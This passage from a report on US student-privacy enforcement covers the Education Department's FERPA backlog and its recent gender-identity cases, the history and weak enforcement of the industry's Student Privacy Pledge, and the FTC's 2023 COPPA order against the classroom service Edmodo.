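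The auditors could not draw a statistical sample because the office didn't know how many complaints it had. Its tracking system, in use since 1997, numbered each letter rather than each complaint. One case could have as many as five numbers, and between letters it might have no open number. The results for the 74 complaints therefore don't generalise, but the auditors could count the investigations listed on a spreadsheet the staff had recently started.

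That list had 285 open investigations at the end of September 2017. Thirty per cent were more than two years old, and the oldest was more than six. The 24 cases the office closed that year had taken 2.2 years on average. By May 2018 the list had grown to 344 open investigations.

Officials estimated that they were about two years behind, but the auditors thought the true figure might be much worse. At 24 cases a year, clearing the backlog of 344 would take more than 14 years. The officials had finished another 31 investigations that year but had not yet sent the closing letters, because the director and deputy director both reviewed everything that went out. Counting those, clearing the backlog would still take more than six years.

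An average investigation took only about 24 hours of staff time, spread over some six months, according to officials. At that rate, the queue of 344 would take one full-time employee about 8,300 hours, or roughly four years. The director estimated that five additional experienced staff could clear it in a year, and five inexperienced ones in two.

The Department had authorised five new posts in fiscal year 2015. The request for the extra staff had listed ending the backlog as the first benefit. Managers gave three of the posts to a new unit that advised schools and wrote guidance. The complaints team got the other two, both entry-level, and lost one of its most experienced people to the new unit. The Department told the auditors that only one of the three advisory posts was senior and that the person who moved later returned part-time to help with complaints. It accepted their main finding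 and all eight recommendations.

The delays hurt people. Sixteen of the 24 closed cases involved records disclosed to someone who should not have had them, and families reported bullying, retaliation and lost jobs as a result. A legal assistance firm filed one complaint in June 2013. The office asked 14 months later whether the client still wanted to proceed, and the client did. Almost two years after that, the firm wrote that it had heard nothing more and no longer represented the client. The office later dismissed the complaint without investigating it.

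The fastest of the 24 cases took just over a year, about six months less than the next fastest, and was the only one a member of Congress had asked about. This is a single case, but officials agreed that they sometimes sped up an investigation after such an enquiry. Otherwise they generally handled complaints in the order they arrived, so a complaint about a policy affecting 8,000 students waited behind disputes that each concerned one child's file.

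Herold (2018), in *Inspector General Blasts Ed. Dept. on FERPA Enforcement*, called the audit "scathing". Leonie Haimson, by then co-chair of the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, told Education Week that parents who complained felt "completely left in the lurch". EPIC, a Washington privacy group, had obtained earlier records from the Department. Its *Department of Ed FERPA Enforcement FOIA Request* reports that officials failed to investigate many complaints, though some may not have met the conditions for investigation.

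### Sorting complaints by risk

On December 20, 2018, less than a month after the audit, the Department changed its procedure. Until then, it had opened a formal investigation into every timely and specific complaint. It concluded that neither the statute nor its own rules required this, and that the practice had lengthened the delays. *Department Announces New Approach to FERPA Enforcement*, by Michiels, a lawyer who advises colleges, describes the new procedure.

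When a school refuses to show or correct a record, the office now acts as a go-between. The Department reasoned that these complaints are urgent for the student and often come from a simple misunderstanding of the law. When someone discloses a record by accident, the office helps the school prevent a repeat. It reserves formal investigations for serious risks, which it judges partly by how many students they affect.

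The change should help with vendors. Terms like K12's apply to every pupil in a school, so a complaint about them would get priority. But it disadvantages families with individual grievances, because the office may advise the school without ever ruling on whether it broke the law. The auditors had recommended that the office take the riskiest complaints first and investigate every complaint that met the criteria. The Department agreed to both in October 2018. Two months later, it met the second recommendation by reducing the number of complaints that required an investigation.

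The office did improve. In June 2021 Robert Scott, who chaired the House education committee, asked the Inspector General to review the office again. Bruce (2022), the Inspector General's reply, reported that the office had significantly reduced the backlog, could now say how many complaints it had and where each one stood, and had completed six of the eight recommended fixes. It was settling about a third of its open complaints informally. As of May 2022 it had 11 caseworkers and was conducting two investigations it had opened itself. The director said that FERPA required the office only to respond to complaints, not to monitor schools.

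The same letter announced the end of a second audit, begun in September 2021. The U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General's *Closure of the Office of Inspector General’s Audit of the Department’s Enforcement* (2022) says the audit ended because the auditors had seen no significant risks, the audited office had made progress, and the auditors were short of staff. It also acknowledges that their evidence was "not sufficient to answer our audit objective". The improvement is credible, but the evidence for it comes largely from interviews with the audited office and from that office's own records.

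The office had still not resolved the policy questions that had stalled some complaints, including 21 in 2017. It told the auditors that it was preparing a rule to address those questions. As of June 2026, the regulation on sanctions still had its December 2011 wording, so the penalties for vendors had not changed.

### Penalties on paper

The Department is not publicly known to have ever withheld a school's funding over FERPA or imposed the five-year ban on a vendor. Barrett and Vance say only that financial penalties against schools are "rare". The auditors mention no use of either sanction in the 24 cases the office closed in fiscal year 2017. The office couldn't count its own complaints, so it might have lost track of an early case, but a district's loss of federal funding would have made the news.

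### The cases of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Department told state school superintendents that it would treat schools hiding a child's gender identity from parents as a "priority concern." According to the Department's announcement, its staff opened investigations later that year into four Kansas districts, including Kansas City, Kansas, which has more than 21,000 students, after a complaint from the Defense of Freedom Institute, an advocacy group. Advocacy groups have no standing to make their own FERPA complaints, so the Department was evidently willing to act without waiting for a parent to file one.

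Kansas City's policy was that staff should not reveal a student's transgender status to others, including parents. The U.S. Department of Education announced in April 2026 that all four districts had violated FERPA. Kansas City declined to sign a settlement, and on June 30 the Education Department said it would pursue the district together with the Justice Department, under an agreement the two departments had made that month. The district told KSHB that it had complied with federal and state law (*KCK schools fire back after Justice, Education Depts. allege violations of law*, 2026).

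The Justice Department sued on September 1, asking a federal judge to declare that the district had broken FERPA and a related law on sensitive surveys, and to order the district to stop enforcing its guidelines (Zeman, 2026, *Trump Admin. Says School District Facilitates ‘Gender Transitions,’ Files Suit*). Education Secretary Linda McMahon said that for decades these laws "went unenforced". The Kansas City case reached a finding in about eight months and court in just over a year, whereas the Agora parent had waited almost five years for a finding.

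O'Neil (2026) called the Kansas suit the first of its kind. Its subject is new, and so is its target, a school district, but the government had already gone to court to enforce FERPA against Miami University. It sued Miami to keep student records from outsiders, while in Kansas it is suing to give parents more access to them.

Most of the other recent cases are also about parents' access. The U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Cracks Down on School Districts Secretly “Transitioning” Students*, a July 2026 announcement, covers Anne Arundel County in Maryland and Ann Arbor in Michigan. In August the Department began enforcement against two more of the Kansas districts, Olathe and Shawnee Mission. Olathe denied ever violating FERPA (Johnson County Post, *Shawnee Mission, Olathe schools face federal enforcement action over transgender student policies*, 2026). In November officials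 opened investigations of five more districts (Gibbs, *School Districts in Five States Face Probes Into Hiding Gender Information*). *3 California districts under federal probe for ethnic studies materials* (Modan, 2026) covers a different dispute, in which the Department objected to class activities it called "invasive questionnaires".

Whether these districts broke the law is still in dispute. Their policies generally exist to protect students who have not told their families about their gender identity. On December 2, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that schools must give parents gender identity records on request. *Justice Department says schools must share gender identity records with parents* (Lumpkin, 2026) notes that the opinion is not binding but signals the position the government will take in court. In *New DOJ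 Opinion Signals Stepped-Up FERPA and PPRA Enforcement*, AASA, the school superintendents' association, read the opinion as a sign of tougher enforcement.

One of the findings, against California's education department, involved a vendor. The US Department of Education objected that "gender support plans" had been kept secret and that a student software company had been petitioned to hide name changes and pronouns from parents. Its concern was parents' access to information rather than the company's sharing of data with others. A separate dispute, over a study of college students' voting, did involve an outside recipient of student data. The College Fix's *Controversial college voting study partnership dissolved over FERPA privacy concerns* (2026) reported in May that the study's partnership had ended and that students' personal data would no longer go to a third-party vendor. None of these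 cases concerned a company using pupils' data to build or train a product, which is the question AI raises for schools.

It is unclear how many people the Department has left to investigate FERPA cases. The 2022 count of 11 caseworkers predates its decision in March 2025 to cut its workforce by about half, and its announcements of the recent cases give no newer figure. The agreement with the Justice Department gives it more lawyers for going to court, but helps less with the earlier work of reading a vendor's contract and finding out where the data went.

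### Would tougher enforcement have hurt pupils?

Defenders of the Department's restraint usually argue that its main sanction, withholding federal money, would hurt the pupils whose records were at risk. That money pays for extra teaching for poor children and support for disabled children, who would lose these services because their district had signed a careless contract. Barrett and Vance point out that the Department must in any case try to bring a school into compliance before it withholds funds.

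This is a good reason not to withhold money, but it doesn't justify taking years to reach a finding, since a finding alone doesn't harm pupils. The Miami University order had also shown that there were other ways to make a school comply. The vendor ban is a harder case because a penalty aimed at a company could also do real damage to a school. A district forced to drop its student information system in the middle of a year would struggle to record attendance or produce transcripts. The objection is weak for a reading app that the school could replace in a week.

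The other defence is that advice prevents violations. By 2022 the Department's help desk was answering about 3,000 questions a year about FERPA, and in fiscal year 2021 it answered 96% of them within two weeks. Its staff also visited 16 schools and agencies that year and gave talks on topics including how to vet technology vendors. Barrett and Vance reported almost universal praise for the service from state and local officials. A district that calls before signing a contract can fix its terms before sharing any data, which is no longer possible when the Department issues a finding five years later.

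The auditors accepted that advice could reduce complaints, but the office had no figures to show that it did, and its director thought complaints were increasing. Advice also goes to the schools that ask for it, and a school that had copied its vendor's terms without reading them, or a vendor that was breaking those terms, had little reason to call. After 2018 the office cut its backlog while still running the help desk, which suggests that it did not have to choose between advising schools and handling complaints.

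The Kansas City case is the strongest evidence that the office could have worked faster in earlier cases. Once the Secretary had made the subject a priority, the office reached its finding in eight months, under the same statute and with the same formal sanctions. It could have acted as quickly on a vendor's terms of use.

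## The Student Privacy Pledge, 2014 to 2025

The Student Privacy Pledge was a list of commitments about student data that any company serving American schools could sign publicly. It offered schools a promise from vendors, over whom FERPA gave the Department of Education little power. The Future of Privacy Forum and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with about 800 member companies, wrote the pledge and published it on October 7, 2014, less than six months after inBloom announced its closure. Nearly 500 companies signed over the next decade. The Forum publicly removed two of them, both after data breaches, and retired the pledge in April 2025.

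### What the companies promised

Two members of Congress, Jared Polis of Colorado and Luke Messer of Indiana, had called a meeting on student privacy before the pledge appeared. Messer hoped the pledge would inform the debate over "what, if any, legislative remedy may be needed", so some of its supporters probably saw it as an alternative to a new federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* (2014) names fourteen first signatories, including Microsoft, the classroom network Edmodo, and Amplify, the News Corporation business that had absorbed inBloom's main software contractor, Wireless Generation. Inside Privacy's *Microsoft and Other Leading K-12 School Service Providers Pledge* notes that Google and Apple were absent. Google signed later. Molnar's *Ed-Tech Companies Pledge Data-Privacy Protections, Draw Skepticism* (2014) reports that some advocacy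 groups doubted from the first day that self-regulation would protect anyone.

The pledge contained twelve commitments, six things to do and six not to do. A signatory promised to collect and use student data only for educational purposes that the school, parent or student had authorised. It would not sell the data, use it to target advertising at students based on their behaviour, build profiles of them for other purposes, or keep the data longer than the work required. It would tell schools and parents what it collected, give them notice and a choice before changing its privacy policy, help them see and correct records, and run a security programme suited to the sensitivity of the data. It would require its subprocessors, and any company that bought it, to follow the same terms.

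On paper, the pledge went further than federal law. It covered what pupils did inside an app as well as the records schools uploaded, and it had no cut-off at age 13. It also applied without a formal contract. If a teacher signed a class up for an app by clicking "agree", a company that had signed the pledge owed those pupils the same duties as if their district had negotiated a contract.

The 2020 text defined educational purposes broadly, though, including the "development and improvement of products/services intended for educational/school use." On a natural reading, a signatory could use pupils' identifiable answers to build a new product for other schools without breaking the pledge. FTC staff guidance on COPPA is stricter for children under 13, because a school can consent only to uses that benefit the school.

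The list of signatories grew quickly. It had 200 names by November 2015, and by then President Obama, the National PTA and the National School Boards Association had endorsed the pledge, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Reaches 200 Signatories* (2015). The list passed 300 the next year, and the forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Signatories* eventually gave a count of 498.

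### Why breaking it could be illegal

Signing cost a company almost nothing, so the pledge's force depended on a legal argument, which the Future of Privacy Forum explained in its *Student Privacy Pledge Guidelines*. A company that signs makes a public statement about how it treats student data. If it behaves differently, the statement is false, and the FTC can bring a deception case under Section 5 of the FTC Act. State attorneys general can do the same under their own consumer protection laws. Schools that copy the pledge's terms into their contracts may be able to enforce them too.

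Under this argument, the FTC does not have to prove that a leak injured anyone, because a deception case requires only a promise that matters to customers and conduct that contradicts it. In principle, signing the pledge made its commitments legally enforceable against the company.

The pledge's legal force had some obvious gaps. It did not bind companies that never signed. The FTC Act does not reach most nonprofits, yet the nonprofit Code.org was among the first signatories, and the College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT, joined later. The Future of Privacy Forum responded that state consumer laws usually have no such limit, and that Massachusetts and Illinois had both taken action against nonprofits under theirs. A first offence under Section 5 of the FTC Act also rarely brings a large fine. Families could not bring a case themselves. The Forum advised parents with a concern to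 contact the company, then perhaps the school or the Forum, and to complain to the FTC if the violation was serious.

The pledge's vague wording was a less obvious problem. Its security clause committed a company to a programme "reasonably designed" to protect data, with safeguards "appropriate to the sensitivity of the information". To show that a company had broken this promise, a prosecutor would have to argue about what both phrases required. A specific promise, such as encrypting every record, would have been easier to test.

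Before listing a company, the Forum's staff read its privacy policy for obvious contradictions. They didn't inspect its systems, and a note under the commitments warned that the pledge was "not a third-party audit".

### Google and the school login

At the start of December 2015, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained to the FTC that Google had broken the pledge. Schools were giving pupils Google accounts and cheap Google laptops called Chromebooks, and EFF alleged three violations. The first two, according to Fortune (2015), were that Google collected information on pupils' use of its non-educational services, and that it turned on Chrome Sync, which copies a user's browsing history and settings to Google, by default. InformationWeek's *EFF Accuses Google Of Violating Student Privacy* describes the third, that Google let school administrators choose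 settings that shared student information in ways the pledge forbade. EFF's lawyer, Nate Cardozo, argued that Google needed parents' express consent to use the data to improve its products, according to THE Journal's *EFF Complaint Charges Google with Collecting Student Data Despite Privacy Pledge* (2015).

Google insisted that it was keeping its promises, though EFF said the company had agreed to turn off the Sync default. Jules Polonetsky, director of the Future of Privacy Forum, said the complaint had no merit. The Forum argued that schools, parents and students could all change the Sync setting, that many schools needed Sync because pupils shared machines, and that Google did not use the data for behavioural advertising and otherwise used it only in aggregated, anonymous form.

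That answer was strong on advertising but weak on collection. The pledge also barred signatories from collecting student data beyond what an educational purpose required, and collecting a child's whole browsing history is hard to justify on that basis. When Senator Al Franken followed up, Google acknowledged that it collected and mined the personal information of pupils who moved from its school products to services such as YouTube. It said it did not use this information to target advertisements but did not rule out other commercial uses, according to Herold (2017), in *Mississippi Attorney General Sues Google Over Student-Data Privacy*.

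The dispute was over whether a general product becomes a school service when a pupil reaches it through a school login. EFF thought it did, at least where the data existed only because of that login. SIIA argued that the pledge allowed the collection even then. The FTC could have settled this, but more than a year later it had not publicly taken up the complaint.

The next challenge came in January 2017, when Mississippi's attorney general, Jim Hood, sued Google in state court for unfair and deceptive practices, citing its policies, its contracts and the pledge. He asked for up to $10,000 for every school account opened in the state. More than half of Mississippi's roughly 500,000 pupils had one, so the theoretical total was above $2.5 billion. Hood's office had "tested" several student accounts and one staff account, but it wouldn't describe the tests and included no evidence in the lawsuit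 that the alleged tracking took place. The Future of Privacy Forum again sided with Google, stating in *The Student Privacy Pledge is a Binding Legal Commitment* that the pledge covered only Google's education suite and did not apply when pupils moved on to YouTube or Maps with their school's permission.

New Mexico sued Google in February 2020, mainly under COPPA, but also accused it of misrepresentation over the pledge (Meadows, 2020). A federal court dismissed the suit that September because the state had not shown that Google was wrong to rely on schools for parental consent. The court gave the state a few weeks to file an amended complaint (Hunton, *New Mexico AG Suit Against Google Regarding Alleged Violations of COPPA Dismissed*, 2020).

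### What the definitions left out

EFF returned to the pledge in 2016, saying it generally liked the twelve commitments but criticising the definitions they relied on. The Forum rewrote those definitions in 2020, and EFF criticised the new ones in 2021 in a post led by Rob Ferrari, a legal intern.

The 2014 text protected "student personal information", meaning data that a company both collected and maintained "on an individual level" and linked to "personally identifiable information", which the text did not define. EFF read this to mean that a company could freely collect a pupil's search history as long as it didn't attach a name. FERPA is broader because it also covers details that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify the pupil.

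In 2020 the Forum switched to the definition in a California law, the Student Online Personal Information Protection Act. That definition gives a long list of examples, including search activity, location, voice recordings and persistent identifiers, so it met much of the 2016 objection. Ferrari complained that it was still circular because it relies on the undefined term "personally identifiable information", and noted that the Forum had once criticised the law for this. The definition is circular, but the list probably made that matter little in practice.

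Ferrari's objection to the exception for "de-identified" data is much stronger. The 2020 text excluded such data without defining the term. A company might build a detailed profile of a child, replace the name with an ID number and consider itself exempt from the pledge. Location data can identify someone even without a name, because it traces a daily routine. Ferrari conceded that a standard would be hard to write and that re-identification keeps getting easier, but argued that even a minimum requirement would have closed most of the gap.

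The other disputed term was "school service provider", which the 2014 text defined as a company providing a service both designed and marketed for schools. This definition excluded general-audience websites and apps, even when a teacher used them in class. EFF read it as also excluding the makers of laptops and tablets.

The 2020 text muddled this further. One sentence covered any service "marketed for use in" schools, and the next excluded general products "not designed and marketed for schools". Ferrari pointed to Beanstack, a reading-challenge program sold to schools, libraries, companies and consumers, whose maker had signed the pledge. It was unclear whether the maker could answer a parent's complaint by saying it had marketed Beanstack to schools but not designed it for them. A company could also join the list with one qualifying product, while its other products stayed outside the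 pledge. A school that saw a familiar brand on the list could easily assume that all the brand's software was covered.

The Forum called that assumption one of the most common misunderstandings about the pledge. It argued that a company selling a general product should not have to change it just because a school buys it, and that most state privacy laws make the same distinction. This seems fair for a spreadsheet that a school office uses. It is less persuasive when a school gives every pupil an account and sets homework that requires it, because the pupils have no more choice about using the general product than about using the gradebook.

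Ferrari also objected that the new pledge required notice of changes to "education" privacy policies, which it never defined, where the old one had covered "consumer" privacy policies. A company might therefore change a general policy that also governed its school products without telling anyone. Many commitments also did not apply if the school, parent or student authorised something else, and a parent can authorise a great deal by not noticing a setting. On this point the pledge was no weaker than the law, since FERPA and COPPA both let schools make decisions for parents, but the industry had presented it as going beyond federal requirements.

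The 2020 revision also added commitments to give schools and families resources on using signatories' products safely and to "incorporate privacy and security" when developing those products. Neither commitment had a minimum standard, and Ferrari thought a company could meet the first by providing a manual.

### How the Forum policed the list

Ferrari also observed that the Forum apparently had no system for regularly checking whether signatories complied. It waited for a complaint or a news report, then marked the company as "under review" on the website and asked it questions, normally allowing 30 days for answers. The Forum said it aimed to work with the company to fix the problem. It had no power to demand documents or inspect servers. All four reviews it announced began with outsiders' findings.

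In July 2018 the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the College Board after hearing concerns that colleges and other partners were passing on student data they had received from it. The College Board banned the practice, took steps to make sure partners complied and appointed a chief privacy officer. The Forum's *The College Board's Student Privacy Pledge Status* then announced its return to the list. The pledge worked as intended in this case, but questions about the College Board's conduct continued. In 2024 it agreed to pay New York $750,000 over violations of the state's student privacy law, as Wilson Sonsini's *Time to Hit the Books for Student Privacy Compliance* (2024) describes.

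Illuminate Education, whose software tracked pupils' progress, behaviour and disabilities, was the first company the Future of Privacy Forum removed from the pledge. After press coverage of a breach in which an intruder had reached Illuminate's databases between December 2021 and January 2022, the Forum asked whether the company had encrypted all its student data. In several exchanges, Illuminate would not say that it had. In August 2022 the Forum concluded that it probably hadn't, which would break both the pledge's security commitment and its promise to obey applicable laws, since New York requires encryption. The Forum referred the case to the FTC and to the attorneys general of California and New York, according to its *FPF Drops Illuminate Education from Student Privacy Pledge*. The FTC later alleged that Illuminate had stored student data in plain text.

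Raptor Technologies, a school safety company, had a better outcome. Security researchers had found an estimated 4 million of its records, including personal details of students, parents and staff, in online storage with no password. The Future of Privacy Forum found that Raptor had set up the storage wrongly and had no contact point for people reporting security flaws. It also found that Raptor had a strong security programme overall, with regular outside audits, and had fixed both faults quickly. The Forum restored Raptor to the pledge in March 2024 and wrote to all the other signatories about the two mistakes, according to its *FPF Restores Raptor Technologies to the Student Privacy Pledge*. Raptor told the Forum that, after an outside review, it had no evidence of misuse.

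Another breach, this time at PowerSchool, led to a removal from the pledge in early 2025. Public reports indicated that the intruder used an account without multi-factor authentication, the second check after a password. The company did not supply further information within the 30 days, and the Future of Privacy Forum announced the removal in *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*. This time the Forum did not mention referring the company to a regulator.

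Illuminate and Raptor had signed the same security clause, and both had exposed children's records. Their different outcomes are defensible because they had promised a reasonable security programme, not a perfect record, and Raptor could point to audits. But the companies that cooperated kept their places, while one that evaded the question and one that did not answer lost theirs. The Forum had no power to investigate and could hardly have judged them much differently. A company with poor security and a cooperative legal department might therefore have kept its place.

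Removing a company from the list did not cancel its contracts or delete any data from its servers. Illuminate still advertised the pledge in its privacy policy after the Forum had dropped the company, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Settlement Against Illuminate Education Highlights Expanding Enforcement of Student Data Privacy Laws* (2025).

### Did any case rest on a broken pledge?

Mississippi and New Mexico had both invoked the pledge in court before the Forum removed Illuminate, but neither suit is known to have produced a ruling that breaking the pledge was deceptive. THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022) slightly overlooked these suits when it reported that nobody had ever tested whether the pledge was enforceable. LA School Report likewise wrote that no regulator had tried to enforce it, and added that companies had long used it as a marketing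 tool.

In November 2025 California's attorney general sued Illuminate over its data breach. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* includes a claim that the company falsely advertised its security. The facts behind that claim include Illuminate's public statement that it had signed the pledge, the text of the pledge's security commitment, and the Forum's decision to remove the company from the pledge. California, New York and Connecticut jointly settled with Illuminate for $5.1 million. The attorneys general said that Illuminate had claimed to comply with the pledge even after it was removed, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Key Takeaways From California, Connecticut, and New York's $5.1M Settlement* (2025).

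The pledge was therefore evidence in a successful case, but only a small part of that case. California's other claims rested on its student privacy, data security and medical confidentiality laws, and it could have sued even if Illuminate had never signed the pledge. No judge weighed the argument based on the pledge. The California Attorney General's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* records an agreed settlement, with no trial and no admission of liability.

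The FTC brought its own case the following month. In the announcement, its consumer protection director, Christopher Mufarrige, said Illuminate had "pledged" to keep children's personal information safe but had not done so. He does not seem to have meant the Student Privacy Pledge. The pledge does not appear in the FTC's *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc*, which bases its two deception counts on the company's privacy policy and on contracts with districts in New York, Connecticut and Colorado. In those contracts, Illuminate promised to encrypt data and, in some cases, to report a breach within 24 or 48 hours. It took months to report its breach, and in some cases nearly two years.

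The FTC did treat broken privacy promises to schools as deception, which supports the theory behind the pledge. But it chose promises that a lawyer could check against a server log or a calendar. The pledge's commitments were meant to be broad enough for hundreds of companies to sign, and because they were broad, a regulator that had a contract to work from had little need of them.

It is unclear how much the Forum's referral contributed. All three authorities that received it acted, but more than three years later, and New York's education department had opened its investigation in April 2022, four months before the referral. When the FTC acted against Edmodo, another of the original signatories, it charged the company with violating COPPA and with unfairness, but not with deception.

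### Had state laws taken its place?

The Forum retired the pledge on April 25, 2025, citing "the changing technological and policy landscape". In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), it said that more than 40 states had passed privacy laws for education technology companies since 2014. It said these laws included many of the pledge's principles, often went further, and applied whether or not a company had signed. John Verdi, the Forum's senior vice president for policy, also told Mollenkamp (2025), in *Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away*, that the pledge had not been written with AI in mind and that he thought it better to build rules for AI from the ground up. Neither explanation mentioned PowerSchool, which the Forum had removed from the pledge only weeks or months before.

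The argument about state laws is mostly right. These laws bind companies that would never sign a pledge, and a state can collect penalties under them without proving that a company misled anyone. Many of the laws also require a contract before a district shares records, so a company has to make specific promises to that district. The College Board and Illuminate both paid money under state law, while no signatory is known to have paid anything for breaking the pledge alone.

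It is harder to credit the pledge with producing those laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Student Privacy Pledge Bolsters Legal Requirements* points out that California's act, which other states have copied most, echoes the pledge's commitments. But California's governor signed that act in late September 2014, about a week before the pledge appeared. Both probably came out of the same alarm over student data that had led to inBloom's closure. The pledge did give companies across the country a common standard while legislatures were still working on laws, and the College Board's change of policy shows that it could sometimes influence a signatory without a lawsuit.

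The state laws cover only forty-odd states. When the pledge ended, families in the others lost a nationwide promise, though a weakly enforced one. Signatories must still honour the pledge for data they collected while they were on the list, but the Forum committed to keeping that list public only until July 31, 2025, and asked companies to delete their references to the pledge. GoGuardian, which monitors pupils' online activity for schools, told Mollenkamp that it would keep meeting all the requirements and would just remove the references. Anyone who wants to hold it to that for newer data will have to rely on its contracts, its published policies and state law.

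The Forum directed companies to substitutes including the National Data Protection Agreement, a standard contract that a district can enforce as a customer, and a voluntary security pledge run by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The CISA pledge is open to some of the same objections as the Student Privacy Pledge.

The laws also have the same gap that EFF complained about in 2015. California's act, like the pledge, covers only services designed and marketed for schools. The pledge bound Microsoft, an original signatory, for its school products but not for software it sold to everyone. An AI chatbot made for the general public falls outside these rules, as YouTube did. If a pupil opens one with a school account, the dispute between EFF and SIIA over what the login changes applies again.

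## The Federal Trade Commission's order against Edmodo

Edmodo, an online classroom service from California, was among the first companies to sign the Student Privacy Pledge. COPPA applied to it regardless of the pledge, because it collected data from hundreds of thousands of children under 13. In May 2023 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, accused Edmodo of collecting that data illegally and using it for advertising. Edmodo settled at once, accepting a $6 million penalty that it did not have to pay and an order to destroy the data and any models built from it.

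### A classroom that any teacher could open

Teachers used Edmodo to hold class discussions, set quizzes, keep a gradebook and send private messages to pupils and parents. Schools could buy a subscription under a contract, but teachers could use the free version without their school's approval. A teacher signed up, entered the class's grade level and gave pupils a link or code to join.

Pupils registered with their names and email addresses. Edmodo also asked for a phone number until July 2020 and, for a short time after that, a date of birth. Pupils could add their school, location and a photograph, and the software recorded each device's IP address, browser and rough location. Children as young as kindergarten age could have accounts. Edmodo estimated that about 600,000 American pupils under 13 used the service in 2020.

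The free version of Edmodo carried advertising from at least 2018. Edmodo used pupils' device identifiers to deliver the ads and let outside advertising networks collect pupils' IP addresses. A Justice Department press release called the ads "targeted", but the government's complaint describes them as contextual, which normally means that they match the page rather than the person looking at it. The COPPA rule treats contextual advertising as part of running a website, and a company that collects only a device identifier for that purpose does not need a parent's consent. Edmodo also collected names and email addresses, so it needed parents' consent, which it had left schools to obtain.

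### The paragraph at the bottom of the terms

A paragraph at the bottom of the second page of Edmodo's terms of service made schools and teachers "solely responsible" for complying with COPPA. It required them to get written consent from every parent and keep the forms in case Edmodo asked for them. It also referred to links for a sample permission slip and further information about the law, but neither link existed. Teachers could open an account without looking at the terms.

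A school can consent on parents' behalf or act as an intermediary, passing the company's notice to parents and collecting their answers. Edmodo claimed to have relied on schools in both ways, but the government argued that neither had produced valid consent.

Schools could not consent on parents' behalf because Edmodo had not given them the notice that COPPA requires. Its sign-up page had one line of small print with links to its terms and privacy policy. Those documents also covered unrelated topics such as intellectual property and international agreements, which the COPPA rule bars from the notice. Schools that paid for a subscription received no proper notice either. Even a fully informed school could not have approved the advertising, because schools can consent only to educational uses.

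When Edmodo relied on schools as intermediaries to get parents' consent, it never properly explained what it expected of them and did not check whether any parent had agreed. Some schools told parents that Edmodo had no advertisements.

### The two counts

The first count alleged that Edmodo breached COPPA in four ways. It had not given parents direct notice, had not made reasonable efforts to ensure that they received it, had not obtained their verifiable consent, and had kept children's data too long. Edmodo had no deletion policy before March 2020, when it had about 36 million student accounts, of which only about one million were active that year. It then began deleting accounts after two years of inactivity, but the government said it had never justified that period.

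The second count alleged that Edmodo violated Section 5 of the FTC Act by unfairly shifting its COPPA duties onto schools without giving them the information needed to carry out those duties. The FTC said this was its first unfairness claim over a company's dealings with schools. An unfairness claim requires an injury, and the government cited both the staff time that schools spent trying to understand a duty that wasn't theirs and the illegal collection of children's data. It argued that schools could not avoid either injury because Edmodo had withheld the facts they needed.

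The argument about staff time is weak. If the paragraph was as hard to find as the government said, few teachers could have spent hours trying to obey it, and the government conceded this in its complaint with the phrase "to the extent schools and teachers even knew". The other injury largely repeats the COPPA count. No judge ruled on the theory, since Edmodo settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

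The claim still matters to vendors because the obvious defence for any company that signs up classrooms one at a time is that the teacher agreed to its terms. Harris Freier, a privacy lawyer quoted in THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023), considered Edmodo's conduct "more extreme" than most vendors' but said some of its practices were not uncommon.

### What the order required

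The parties filed an agreed order with the complaint, as an exhibit to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023). A federal court in California later entered the order.

Edmodo may not make a child hand over more data than an activity reasonably requires in order to take part. COPPA already said this, but the FTC had never written it into an order against a school vendor. Edmodo may no longer use schools as intermediaries at all. It may still rely on a school's own consent, but only under a written agreement with an employee who has the authority to give it. The agreement must:

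- limit the data to educational purposes
- describe everything Edmodo collects, and how it will use and share it
- link to Edmodo's online privacy notice and recommend that the school post it
- record the name and title of the person consenting, who must confirm that they have the authority
- put the data under the school's "direct control".

The order defines direct control as the school's ability to review a child's data, stop its further use or collection, and have the company delete it. FERPA's school official exception uses the same phrase. The Education Department had published no guidance on what it meant when the Agora parent complained.

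The order's definition of an educational purpose is less helpful because it doesn't settle whether vendors may train models on pupils' answers. The definition excludes commercial purposes "unrelated to the provision of the online service" that the school requested, such as advertising or building user profiles. A vendor could argue that training a model is related to the service if the service uses the resulting model.

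Edmodo must also publish a schedule for deleting children's data, generally within a year after the school's agreement ends. For data it already held, the deadlines ran from the day the court entered the order.

| Deadline | What Edmodo had to do |
|---|---|
| 60 days | Destroy children's data from every account without valid consent from a parent or school |
| 90 days | Report under oath how many accounts' parents or schools had agreed, refused or not replied, and confirm the destruction |
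| 90 days | Destroy any model or algorithm built with data collected without valid consent, and confirm this under oath |
| 1 year | File a sworn report on its compliance with each part of the order |

If a parent or school did not reply, Edmodo had to delete the data. Few people were likely to answer a message about a service that had closed, so the rule should have removed nearly all the American children's records.

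Like COPPA, the order protects only children under 13, and it excludes education services that Edmodo provides to foreign governments.

### A penalty that Edmodo did not pay

The court suspended the $6 million penalty because Edmodo could not pay it. The company had given the FTC sworn financial statements, and the full sum becomes due if a court finds that it hid an asset or misstated the value of one. The order mentions only the finances of Edmodo, LLC, so it does not show whether an owner could have paid.

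The law allowed a penalty of up to $50,120 per violation, and the government counted every collection, use or disclosure of a child's data as a separate violation. At one violation for each child who used Edmodo in 2020, the maximum penalty would have exceeded $30 billion, while the agreed penalty was about $10 per child.

Edmodo had closed its American service by about September 2022, while the FTC was investigating, but still had customers abroad. Most of the order's rules on consent and collection would therefore matter only if it returned to the United States. The deletion clauses mattered immediately, because a company can keep the data it has collected after it leaves a market.

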